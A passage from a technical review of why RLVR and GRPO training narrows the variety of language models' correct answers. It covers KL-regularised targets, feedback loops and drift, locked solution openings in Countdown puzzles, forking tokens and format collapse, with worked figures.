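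In the filtered model, the rare answer is three times as likely as it was in the base model, and no correct answer to any problem becomes less likely. PCMD stays at 0.165. A model that reached this target would always be right on any problem the base model could ever solve, and its correct answers would be exactly as varied as before. The drops of more than half in PCMD that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured are therefore losses beyond the filtered model. (They tested on new problems, to which the formula applies only by extension.)

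Real training runs fall well short of this ideal. At β = 0.04, DeepSeek's setting, the formula gives a policy that solves a problem more than 99.99% of the time, even if the base model solves it only once in a million attempts. An actual run would not produce this policy, because a group of 64 rollouts would almost never include a success to learn from.

The objective also gives variety very little weight. A policy that always gives the common answer has a KL divergence of 1.204 from the base model, compared with 1.109 for the filtered model. At β = 0.04, this difference lowers its score by 0.0038, as much as losing 0.4 percentage points of accuracy would. At β = 0.001, it is equivalent to about a hundredth of a percentage point. A policy that drops the rare answer can therefore score higher if doing so makes it slightly more accurate. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs,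 three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and divides its correct answers just as the filtered model does. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time, and it scores higher once β is small enough. When β is zero, the filtered model scores no higher than any other fully correct policy.

### Small differences in reward

The filtered model is the target only if all correct answers get exactly the same reward. Some recipes also adjust the reward for things such as formatting or length, and when β is small, even a slight difference can nearly eliminate an answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose the common answer starts out ten times as likely as the rare one, but is slightly too long and gets 0.99 while the rare one gets 1.00. At β = 0.001, this multiplies the odds in favour of the rare answer by e^(0.01/0.001), or e^10, which is about 22,000,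 so the rare answer becomes about 2,200 times as likely as the common one. If the common answer gets the extra hundredth instead, the rare one makes up only about one in 220,000 correct answers.

With a stronger penalty, the same gap has little effect. At β = 0.04, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by only 1.28, so the common answer is still 7.8 times as likely as the other even when its reward is lower. The two answers are equally likely when β is 0.01/ln 10, or about 0.0043.

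GRPO can turn a tiny difference in reward into a strong training signal. Vojnovic and Yun point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) that standardised advantages stay the same if every reward in the group is shifted or rescaled by the same amount. If seven of eight correct rollouts score 0.99 and the other scores 1.00, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of 2.65, exactly what a single correct rollout gets among seven wrong ones. With 0-or-1 rewards, the all-correct group would have contributed nothing, but here it trains the model on the length deduction as strongly as the group with one correct rollout trains it on correctness. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

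### Is the target itself collapsed?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same ratio formula to argue that common settings define a concentrated target distribution. When rewards differ and β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring outputs. For example, if the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one about 10^43 times more likely. When rewards are equal, outputs keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so no choice of β makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one. The final version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that the objective causes diversity collapse "regardless of the policy optimization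 algorithm used".

The argument is sound for unequal rewards, but for equal rewards it depends on what the target is compared with. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as varied only if every high-reward output has a high probability, and a lopsided split such as 0.909 to 0.091 arguably fails that test. But the base model's correct answers were already split this way. The formula shows that RLVR with equal rewards won't even out a lopsided model, but not that it makes the model more lopsided.

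Kruszewski and colleagues start from almost the same mathematics and conclude that the source of the loss lies "not in the target distribution itself" but in how training approximates it. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because the filtered model is often narrow compared with an even split but has lost nothing compared with the base model. Narrowing means a fall in variety, so the base model is the right comparison here.

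An even split may still be a better goal. Lochab and colleagues prove that it is the safest policy if some correct outputs stop working after training and nobody knows in advance which ones. If the common answer in the example stopped working, an evenly split policy would still be right half the time, while the filtered model would be right only 9% of the time. They also show that the even split is the best policy under a small enough entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability widely. However, this result depends on what counts as one output. If each distinct text counts separately, a method that can be written in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the weight of a method that can be written in one. GX-Chen and colleagues also aim for an even split in their remedy, which adjusts the rewards of good answers.

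### Reversing the penalty

The penalty discussed so far is a *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's outputs. The *forward* version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs. It grows without limit as the policy's probability of any output the reference model can produce approaches zero, so researchers often call it "mass covering". Some use it to try to preserve variety.

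GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under a forward penalty is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two correct answers with the same reward have the same denominator, so the 10 to 1 preference survives here too. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a helpful way to see why. Either kind of KL divergence splits into a part that depends only on how often the policy is correct and two parts that depend on the proportions among the correct outputs and among the wrong ones. A 0-or-1 reward depends only on how often the policy is correct, so the policy does best by keeping the reference model's proportions within each group.

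When rewards are unequal, a forward penalty also concentrates the target, but much less than a reverse penalty does. If the rare answer has a reward of 0.99 and the common one 1.00, at β = 0.001, the rare answer keeps a probability of 0.29%, compared with 0.0005% under the reverse penalty. If the rare answer has the higher reward, the common one keeps 3.0% instead of 0.05%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, in general, the probability left for everything except the top-scoring strategy is at most proportional to β divided by the reward gap, whereas under a reverse penalty it shrinks exponentially. The target is still narrow, but someone who can make a few hundred attempts would benefit from the difference.

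GRPO's penalty may have acted as a forward penalty from the beginning. DeepSeek designed it to estimate the reverse divergence, but Vojnovic and Yun show that, once the policy has settled, the penalty's gradient matches that of the forward divergence. Switching to a forward penalty may therefore change less than it seems to.

A forward penalty also differs from training the policy to match the filtered model by minimising a forward KL divergence, one of the methods Kruszewski and colleagues study. That method penalises the policy for dropping any correct answer. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising reward under a forward penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence from any fixed target.

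### Losses that the target cannot explain

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the equal-reward case directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and either number earned the full reward if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model was more likely to produce.

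Their own formula predicts something different from this result, even though the result looks like support for their theory. With equal rewards, the odds of 1 against 2 should stay the same as in the base model. A run that gives only 1s has gone beyond the target, unless the base model hardly ever answered 2, and a run that gives only 2s has reversed the base model's preference, which the formula rules out for every value of β. But in their simulation with 100 possible outputs and no language model, the trained distribution kept the reference's 15 to 1 preference between two correct answers, as the formula predicts.

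The formula also does not explain why a stronger KL penalty reduced variety further in Kirk and colleagues' RLHF runs.

Dymetman suggests that some models cannot represent the filtered model. To match it token by token, a model would have to weight each possible token by the chance that the finished solution will be correct. On a hard problem, judging that chance may be nearly as difficult as finding the solution.

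He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. His policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by repeating the previous symbol. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct sequences, which the trained policy rarely produces. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone. Other policies with the same restriction could come much closer to the filtered model, but they would be wrong far more often, and at small β the objective favours accuracy.

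It is unclear how much this matters for large language models, which can use everything they have written so far. It is unlikely to explain the experiment with 1s and 2s, where the model only had to keep its existing odds between two numbers. Collapse can also happen without it. When Dymetman gave the policy both earlier symbols as input, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but training from the base model still collapsed at small β, even with exact gradients. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β made the collapse much milder, so the result depended on the path that training took.

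If a trained model's outputs are less varied than the filtered model's, the extra loss must therefore come from secondary rewards or from training that does not reach its target. Training can miss the target because the model cannot represent it or because the updates lead elsewhere. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes the loss to the updates. It argues that training is more likely to reinforce correct outputs that were already likely under the base model, and that it raises their probability by more than that of other correct outputs.

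## How repeated updates favour one correct solution

Training favours one correct solution over another only if it multiplies the first one's probability by a larger factor. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* describes larger gains for likely outputs, but these gains alone don't explain narrowing. They are proportional to each output's starting probability, so the outputs' relative odds stay the same. If one solution rises from 0.30 to 0.60 while another rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the first gains three times as much and is still three times as likely.

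There are two competing accounts of how repeated updates come to favour one correct solution. In one, the average update multiplies the probabilities of likelier solutions by a larger factor, so a solution that is ahead keeps extending its lead. In the other, the average update treats all correct solutions alike, but one pulls ahead by chance because each update uses only a few rollouts.

### The feedback loop

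Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.30, another with probability 0.10, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. On average, a group of eight rollouts will contain 2.4 copies of the common solution and 0.8 of the rare one. GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so the common solution gets three times as much reinforcement in total. It becomes more likely, the next group contains more copies of it, and the next update favours it more strongly. Lochab and colleagues describe this loop and add a final stage, in which the rarer solution hardly ever appears in a group.

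A language model computes a score called a *logit* for each option, and a function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same amount to two logits multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the extra reinforcement shifts the odds towards one option only if it adds more to that option's logit.

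Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the model to a single logit for each final outcome. They assume that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps, and prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. This version leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each advantage is multiplied by its outcome's probability because training reinforces an outcome's logit only when the policy produces that outcome.

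In the example, the model is right 40% of the time, so both correct solutions have an advantage of 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The push on the log of the odds of the common solution over the rare one is 0.30 × 0.6 − 0.10 × 0.6, or 0.12. Because this is positive, those odds increase even though the verifier rewards both solutions equally. If the two were equally likely, the push would be zero, but any small difference between them would grow.

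*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of competition for GRPO. In its equations, a solution's share of the correct answers grows only if it is larger than the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 − PCMD. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, that sum is 0.625, so the first solution's share grows and the second's shrinks. GRPO penalises the most common wrong answer most, so the wrong answers become more evenly spread, unlike the correct ones.

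### The push fades as accuracy rises

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the odds between outcomes grow exponentially. For equal rewards, they assume the advantage can "stay constant" while the leading outcome becomes more likely. With rewards of 0 or 1 that is impossible, because the advantage of every correct solution equals the model's error rate, which falls as the model learns. Once the two solutions have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.19, the model is right 99% of the time and the advantage is 0.01. The push is then the advantage times the gap between the two probabilities, 0.01 × 0.61, or about 0.006. That is a twentieth of its earlier value, although the gap has tripled. Lochab and colleagues also hold the advantage fixed in a theorem on "compounding divergence", and conclude that the odds diverge at an increasing speed.

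With two correct solutions and one wrong answer, the equations have an exact solution. Starting from 0.30 and 0.10, they give:

| Accuracy | Odds, common to rare | Probability of rare solution | Push, plain reward | Push, GRPO with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 to 1 | 10% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 10% | 0.070 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 4.0% | 0.0091 | 0.024 |
| 99.9% | 74 to 1 | 1.3% | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |

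GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the push two to three times as large. The push still shrinks as accuracy rises, because at 99% accuracy about 92% of groups are entirely correct and contribute nothing. Rad and colleagues find that it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the error rate, because their equations assume large groups.

Late in training, the odds in this model grow roughly with the square root of training time, so increasing them tenfold takes about a hundred times as much training. The collapse approaches completion if training continues indefinitely, but not exponentially fast.

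The fade comes too late to preserve much variety, however. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the odds of the common correct solution over the rare one have risen from 3:1 to 24:1, and PCMD has dropped from 0.375 to 0.077. The rare solution is also less likely than it was before training, whereas the filtered model would have raised it to 25%. The loop can therefore cause large losses of variety, even though the claim of exponential collapse is wrong. A table summarising the paper's claims has the more careful wording that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse".

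Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds with or without KL regularization, as long as the objective is still the average reward. Adding a KL penalty changes that objective, so the condition greatly weakens the claim. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, converges under a KL penalty, equally good options end up in the same proportions as at the start. This agrees with the formula for the best policy. But the penalty's effect on a solution's logit is also multiplied by that solution's probability, so a solution that has become very rare recovers slowly. This may partly explain why Dymetman's policies collapsed at small β even with exact gradients.

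A small experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how a solution can get its initial lead. A policy trained with GRPO moved across a grid towards two goals with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. It reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. A mathematical method that can be written out in many ways may have a similar early advantage over one that can be written in only a few.

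### Drift in a small population

The competing account draws on population genetics. In the Wright–Fisher model, as *Population genetics* (2024) presents it, a population has a fixed size and each member carries one variant of a gene. Each new generation is a random sample from the last, drawn with replacement. No variant has any advantage, but chance makes some more common and others rarer until one takes over. Geneticists call this random change *genetic drift* and the takeover *fixation*.

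PCMD is what geneticists call heterozygosity. In the Wright–Fisher model, it falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average, where N is the population size. After ten generations, a population of 8 keeps about 26% of its original variety and a population of 64 keeps about 85%. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the same parallel for language models trained repeatedly on their own text.

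In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model how GRPO changes the odds between two solutions. In their equations, the change depends on the difference between the solutions' scores. GRPO scores all correct solutions equally, so the odds between any two of them stay the same. They call this neutral stability, which means that nothing restores the odds after a disturbance. Sampling a limited batch disturbs the odds at every step, and the policy drifts until one solution or a small subset has nearly all the probability.

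STaR, by contrast, is an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. In the same framework, it favours whichever correct solution is already most likely, so the model collapses onto that solution even without random fluctuations.

GRPO drifts much more slowly than a Wright–Fisher population of eight, because each update adjusts the policy slightly instead of replacing it with the latest sample. Rad and colleagues, who include drift as well as their feedback loop, find that the random fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so groups four times as large would halve them. Drift and the feedback loop both fade as accuracy rises, because a group of eight correct rollouts produces no update, however unevenly it is divided between solutions.

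### Why the two accounts disagree

Both accounts use the same rewards and a softmax over solutions, but they differ in how the gradient changes the policy.

Sinha and colleagues assume an ordinary gradient step on the logits. A solution's logit then rises by its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the more common of two correct solutions gets the larger rise. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume a *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how far it moves the probabilities instead of the logits. This cancels the multiplication by probability, leaving

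$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = a_i - a_j$$

which is zero whenever both solutions are correct.

One large step from the earlier example shows the difference. The advantages are 0.6 for the correct solutions and −0.4 for the wrong answer, and the learning rate is 1.

| | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answer | Odds, common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3.0 |
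| Ordinary gradient | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 3.4 |
| Natural gradient | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 | 3.0 |

Rad and colleagues compare the two rules. The neutral rule also follows from an update that penalises the policy's KL divergence from the previous policy and moves in one step to the best policy under that penalty. Mroueh's analysis of GRPO similarly solves each step exactly, so the proportions among correct outputs also stay unchanged there.

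In practice, GRPO training takes neither kind of step exactly. It computes an ordinary gradient, which favours the feedback account, but it does so for network weights shared across many solutions and prompts, and standard optimizers such as Adam then rescale the step for each weight. The equations are therefore more useful for identifying which forces exist than for predicting how a particular model will behave. Rad and colleagues' experiments tested how verifier errors affect a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Python. They did not test the predicted competition among correct solutions, so they leave the question unsettled.

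Drift and the feedback loop would produce different results. Under pure drift, a solution's share stays the same on average, so its chance of taking over equals its initial share. A solution that starts with 40% of the correct answers should take over in 40% of runs. Under the feedback loop, a solution that starts clearly ahead should take over in nearly every run. Larger groups should preserve variety if drift is the main cause, but they would do little to stop the feedback loop.

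### A simulation with three correct outputs

Lochab and colleagues tested GRPO on a policy small enough to observe completely. It had 20 possible outputs, each with its own logit, and three of them were correct. They trained it for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each, and tracked how its correct answers were split among the three correct outputs.

When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, one of them came to dominate in each of the five runs. It was the first output in three runs, the second in one and the third in one. The deterministic equation cannot explain this, because under it equal probabilities stay equal. The tie is broken by random sampling, which nearly always produces some of the outputs more often than others. Eight rollouts, for instance, cannot be divided equally among three outputs.

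The first output won all five runs when the starting shares were 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, and all five when they were 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Pure drift would produce five wins out of five only about 1% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second. So in this simulation, the feedback loop mostly determines the winner unless no output starts ahead, in which case chance does. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because a policy with one logit per output, trained by ordinary gradient steps, has the feedback loop built in.

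The collapse was also incomplete after 300 steps. Entropy among correct outputs was about 32% of its maximum for the milder lead and 16% for the larger one. If the other two correct outputs split the remainder equally, the dominant output would have made up about 91% of correct answers in the first case and 97% in the second. This is consistent with a push towards one solution that weakens as accuracy rises, but 300 steps may also have been too few for a full collapse.

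Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The comparison is a little misleading, because one colour does not normally take over in a standard urn. The average share of each colour across many runs never changes, and each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills, so they settle at a random mixture. The simulated policy moved closer to a single solution because its gradient steps favour the solution that is already most likely.

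Dang and colleagues analyse a similar setting, with several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that without a KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO will, with probability 1, collapse onto a single good option. For GRPO, however, the proof puts a lower limit on the sampling noise by considering only groups that contain both right and wrong rollouts. Such groups become rare as accuracy rises, so the theorem is little help in estimating how long the collapse would take.

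### When a solution is too rare to sample

On-policy training can reinforce a solution only if the current policy produces it. The formula behind pass@k also gives the chance that a solution appears in a group of samples. In a group of eight, a solution that the policy produces 10% of the time has a 57% chance of appearing, one produced 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance, and one produced 0.1% of the time has a 0.8% chance. Lochab and colleagues place the threshold around 1 divided by the group size, because most groups lack a solution much rarer than that.

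An all-correct group produces no update, so a rare solution can appear in a group without recovering. If the model is right 99% of the time and the rare solution has a probability of 1%, only about 0.5% of groups of eight will contain both the rare solution and a mistake. Even in those groups, the rare solution tends to fall further behind. If a group has one copy of it, six copies of the common solution and one wrong answer, an ordinary gradient step raises the common solution's logit six times as much as the rare solution's.

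When most of a policy's answers are wrong, an update can take so much probability from them that even correct solutions missing from the group become more likely. In the earlier example, the rare solution's probability first rises, and falls back to 10% only when accuracy reaches 90%. Once the model is mostly right, wrong answers have little probability left to lose, so the common solution gains probability as the rare one loses it. The early rise is an exception to the argument of Lochab and colleagues, who call the loss irreversible and say that a solution missing from a group always loses probability when the others gain.

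*Structural Drift* (2010) describes fixation and deletion in genetics as *absorbing states*, meaning that once a variant has taken over or disappeared, resampling alone cannot change anything. Loss is less strict in a language model because a softmax never gives an output a probability of exactly zero. The model can still produce a lost solution, and someone who draws thousands of samples may find it. Training rarely finds it because it draws so few samples per problem. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' runs, the model made only 128 attempts at each training problem. Over 128 attempts, a solution that stayed at 1% would have a 72% chance of appearing at least once, and one at 0.1% would have a 12% chance.

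The simulation made 300 updates on a single problem, but a real run may return to each problem only a handful of times. This gives a feedback loop or drift little time to favour one solution through updates on that problem alone. For the loss of variety to become large, updates on one problem must also change what the model does on others, for example by strengthening a general habit of starting with a particular technique.

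*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives evidence that training on some questions can make a model's answers less varied on others. It compares how many training questions a model solved over the course of reinforcement learning with how many the unchanged base model solved in the same number of samples. The trained model was ahead at first but eventually solved fewer. If training on one question did not affect the others, it should never have fallen behind, because a question with no correct answers produces no update and the model would keep answering it as the base model does. But the model's answers became less varied even on the questions it had not solved, and they were less varied on those than on the questions as a whole.

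## Where variety is lost, within a solution and across problems

If training on one problem strengthens a general habit, such as a preferred way to begin, variety should disappear at particular points in a solution. A method can drop out of a model's answers because the model no longer starts on it, or because it starts but can no longer finish. In the first case the model can still use the method, and a prompt that gets it started could bring the method back.

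### Starting a solution and finishing it

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated starting from finishing on Countdown puzzles, where a program can list every valid solution. They grouped the solutions by *entrance*, meaning the first number and the first operator. Given 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, the entrance "4 ×" leads to both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. The chance of solving a puzzle through an entrance b is the product of two chances:

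$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{choose } b) \times P(\text{finish} \mid b)$$

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PPO and tested at intervals on 150 new puzzles, with 320 attempts at each puzzle. *Coverage* is the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear at least once in those attempts.

| Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 0.097 |
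| Step 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 0.283 |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 0.111 |

Between steps 50 and 275, coverage fell by two-thirds while accuracy rose 5.6-fold. (The paper's text puts the rise at "more than fiftyfold", which contradicts its table.) The fall in coverage is measured from an early checkpoint, and coverage still ended slightly above the base model's. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so its coverage of 0.097 is a poor measure of how many solutions it could have found. Early training taught the model to put its answers in a valid format, which made their variety measurable, and later training removed most of that variety.

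The clearest evidence comes from 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps. Coverage on these puzzles fell from 0.564 to 0.286, even though accuracy rose from 11.7% to 73.7%. Higher accuracy should have increased coverage, since more correct attempts give more chances to find different solutions.

Another 33 puzzles went from solved to unsolved, and stayed unsolved even with 2,048 attempts. This may be partly because the test cut outputs off at 256 tokens, although training had allowed 1,024. At step 275, only 29.0% of all outputs contained a readable answer and 28.5% were correct, so the model was nearly always right when it answered. Many of the failures may be searches that were cut off before they reached an answer.

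A second run largely avoids this problem. Zhou and Li tested public checkpoints of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B that someone else had trained with GRPO, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. About 94% of the final checkpoint's outputs were in the right format. Between steps 25 and 450, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9% and coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The correct answers used 93% of the possible entrances at the start and 57% at the end.

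### Supplying only the opening

Zhou and Li measured how likely each token in their solver's correct solutions was under an early and a late checkpoint, to find where in a solution the probability had fallen. In the PPO run, tokens before the first operator lost an average of 4.50 nats (units of natural logarithm) each, making them about 90 times less likely. Later tokens lost an average of 0.28 nats each, making them about a quarter less likely. The shift per token, in nats, was therefore 16 times larger before the first operator. In the GRPO run, it was 11 times larger.

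The per-token ratio exaggerates the contrast, because an opening has about two tokens and the rest of a solution about eleven. In total, the opening lost 8.5 nats and the rest lost 3.1, so about three-quarters of the loss was at the opening. Some of that loss may also reflect wording. The final GRPO checkpoint gave the solver's opening tokens a typical probability of about one in three million, which suggests that the solver's phrasing, as well as its arithmetic, was unusual for the model.

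Zhou and Li ran a more direct test, supplying the opening and leaving the rest to the model. They restated each puzzle, chose one or two of its entrances, and added a line such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275 of the PPO run, this raised the share of attempts that reached a valid solution through the chosen entrance from 0.018 to 0.212. Giving the whole first calculation raised it only a little further, to 0.276. About 7% of the possible ways to continue from a given opening reach the target, so the model did much better than guessing.

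The model had become better at finishing with training, since the same openings led to a valid solution only 11.3% of the time at step 50. Twenty-eight openings that the model had each chosen at least 5% of the time at step 50 never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied those openings, the model finished 52.9% of its attempts at step 275, compared with 47.5% at step 50.

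Supplying the opening worked less often in a wider set of 276 entrances that the late model never chose, succeeding only 8.7% of the time. The twelvefold rise from 0.018 to 0.212 also starts unusually low because the model handled the restated puzzle badly. Without a supplied opening, it solved 6.0% of the restated puzzles by any route, compared with 28.5% under its usual prompt. In the GRPO run, supplying the opening raised completion through the chosen entrance from 0.104 to 0.188 but cut the share of attempts that were correct by any route from 0.434 to 0.354. Supplying an unfamiliar opening can therefore increase variety while lowering accuracy.

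### Blending in an early checkpoint

If the late model can still finish the neglected solutions, restoring some of the early model's weights might bring back the variety in its openings. Zhou and Li replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28 of the late PPO model with the average of those layers' weights at steps 50 and 275. On 100 puzzles with 64 attempts each, coverage rose by 37%, from 0.111 to 0.152. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 30.5%, which could be due to chance.

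Simpler changes did less. Asking for a different method or raising the temperature to 1 added at most 0.016 to coverage, and forcing a different first operator added nothing. Taking half the attempts from each checkpoint raised coverage to 0.211, but accuracy fell to 16.1%.

Zhou and Li attribute the benefit of blending specifically to reopened entrances. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because averaging nine layers changes everything those layers do. Blending also recovered only part of the lost coverage. The early checkpoint's coverage was 0.337, although that was measured with five times as many attempts.

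### Longer solutions

In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens of work remain once the entrance is fixed, so the entrance matters more than it would in a long proof. For ordinary mathematics, Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation as a stand-in for the entrance and compared Qwen2.5 base models with RLVR-trained versions on six benchmarks. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Among the smaller model's correct GSM8K answers, it fell from 0.894 to 0.285, equivalent to going from about 2.4 equally likely first calculations to 1.3.

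One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given that 110 are left this year after several changes. Of the base model's 59 correct attempts, 10 worked backwards from 110. None of the trained model's 64 attempts did, and 53 set up an equation.

The trained model could still use many of the first calculations it no longer chose itself. When it was given one that the base model had used but it had not used in 64 attempts, it reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But finishing becomes a larger obstacle as solutions get longer. In four-number Countdown puzzles, the late model's advantage in finishing shrank as more steps remained.

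RLVR sometimes narrows the opening less than this. In the Olmo 3 models, it raised average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 50.8% to 61.3%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.27 to 1.14. Zhou and Li also fine-tuned the GRPO run's starting model on up to four solver-written solutions per puzzle. The fine-tuned model had a coverage of 0.709 at 33.3% accuracy, compared with 0.268 at 42.9% for the final GRPO checkpoint. The comparison is not quite fair to GRPO, because the fine-tuning examples supplied a variety of solutions that the model would have had to find for itself under GRPO. When they continued training the fine-tuned model with GRPO, its token entropy fell to an average of 0.085 over the last 100 updates.

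### The few tokens where solutions branch

A long solution involves choices after the first. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for them by measuring the entropy of the model's choice at each token, using over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At about half of the tokens the entropy was below 0.01, so the choice was almost certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of a fair coin toss.

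The most uncertain tokens, which Wang and colleagues call *forking tokens*, were often words that change the direction of an argument or introduce an assumption, such as "however", "wait", "since" and "suppose". The most certain tokens completed a word, a line of code or a formula. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other tokens.

RLVR mostly left the forks, the uncertain tokens that determine a solution's direction, in the same positions. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model and found that more than 86% of the positions of the most uncertain fifth of tokens were the same before and after training. Entropy changed mostly at tokens that had been uncertain to begin with. Updating only the most uncertain fifth of tokens worked about as well as updating all of them in an 8-billion-parameter model, and better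 in larger ones. So most of the benefit of RLVR comes from updating the forks.

Reinforcement learning updates can remove alternatives by making likely tokens even likelier. Suppose two tokens are possible at some point in a solution, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.33. Raising the likelier token's logit by 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.24, while raising the rarer token's logit by the same amount raises it to 0.43. Correct rollouts consist mostly of likely tokens, because they are sampled from the policy, so reinforcing them usually lowers entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of falling entropy. Entropy also depended on the clipping threshold, the use of outdated rollouts and the diversity of the training data.

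The fall can be steep. In a run that Verma logged, the token entropy of a search agent went from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Cui and colleagues fitted a formula in 2025 that relates a model's score R to its entropy H, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. When a is positive, the equation implies that a model's score rises only as its entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

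Later comparisons show entropy alone is a poor guide to performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the models solved 61% and 71% of MATH500. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently score better.

Average token entropy is also a weak measure of how many approaches a model takes. If a model chooses once in a 500-token solution between two equally likely methods, losing one of them lowers the average by only 0.693/500, or about 0.0014. The average can also fall a long way without the model losing any methods, if it settles on one way to phrase each step.

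### One format replaces the others

One of the earliest choices in a solution is its format, such as whether to write a program or explain the steps in words. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tracked this choice in *Echo Chamber*, using small models that they pretrained from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. That data included three sets of worked mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each have their own style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in plain language.

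They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K. A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first pass through the training problems, when its accuracy also rose most. Its pass@64 declined slightly towards the end of training. With a KL penalty ten times stronger, the model kept some plain-language solutions and reached about the same accuracy, and its pass@64 did not decline.

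The most common format did not always win. One model began with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and ended up with TinyGSM's. This differs from the competition between two fully correct solutions, because formats can differ in accuracy. Zhou and Li give a formula for the average push on an option's logit, which applies equally well to entrances and formats:

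$$\text{push on } b = q_b(\mu_b - \bar{\mu})$$

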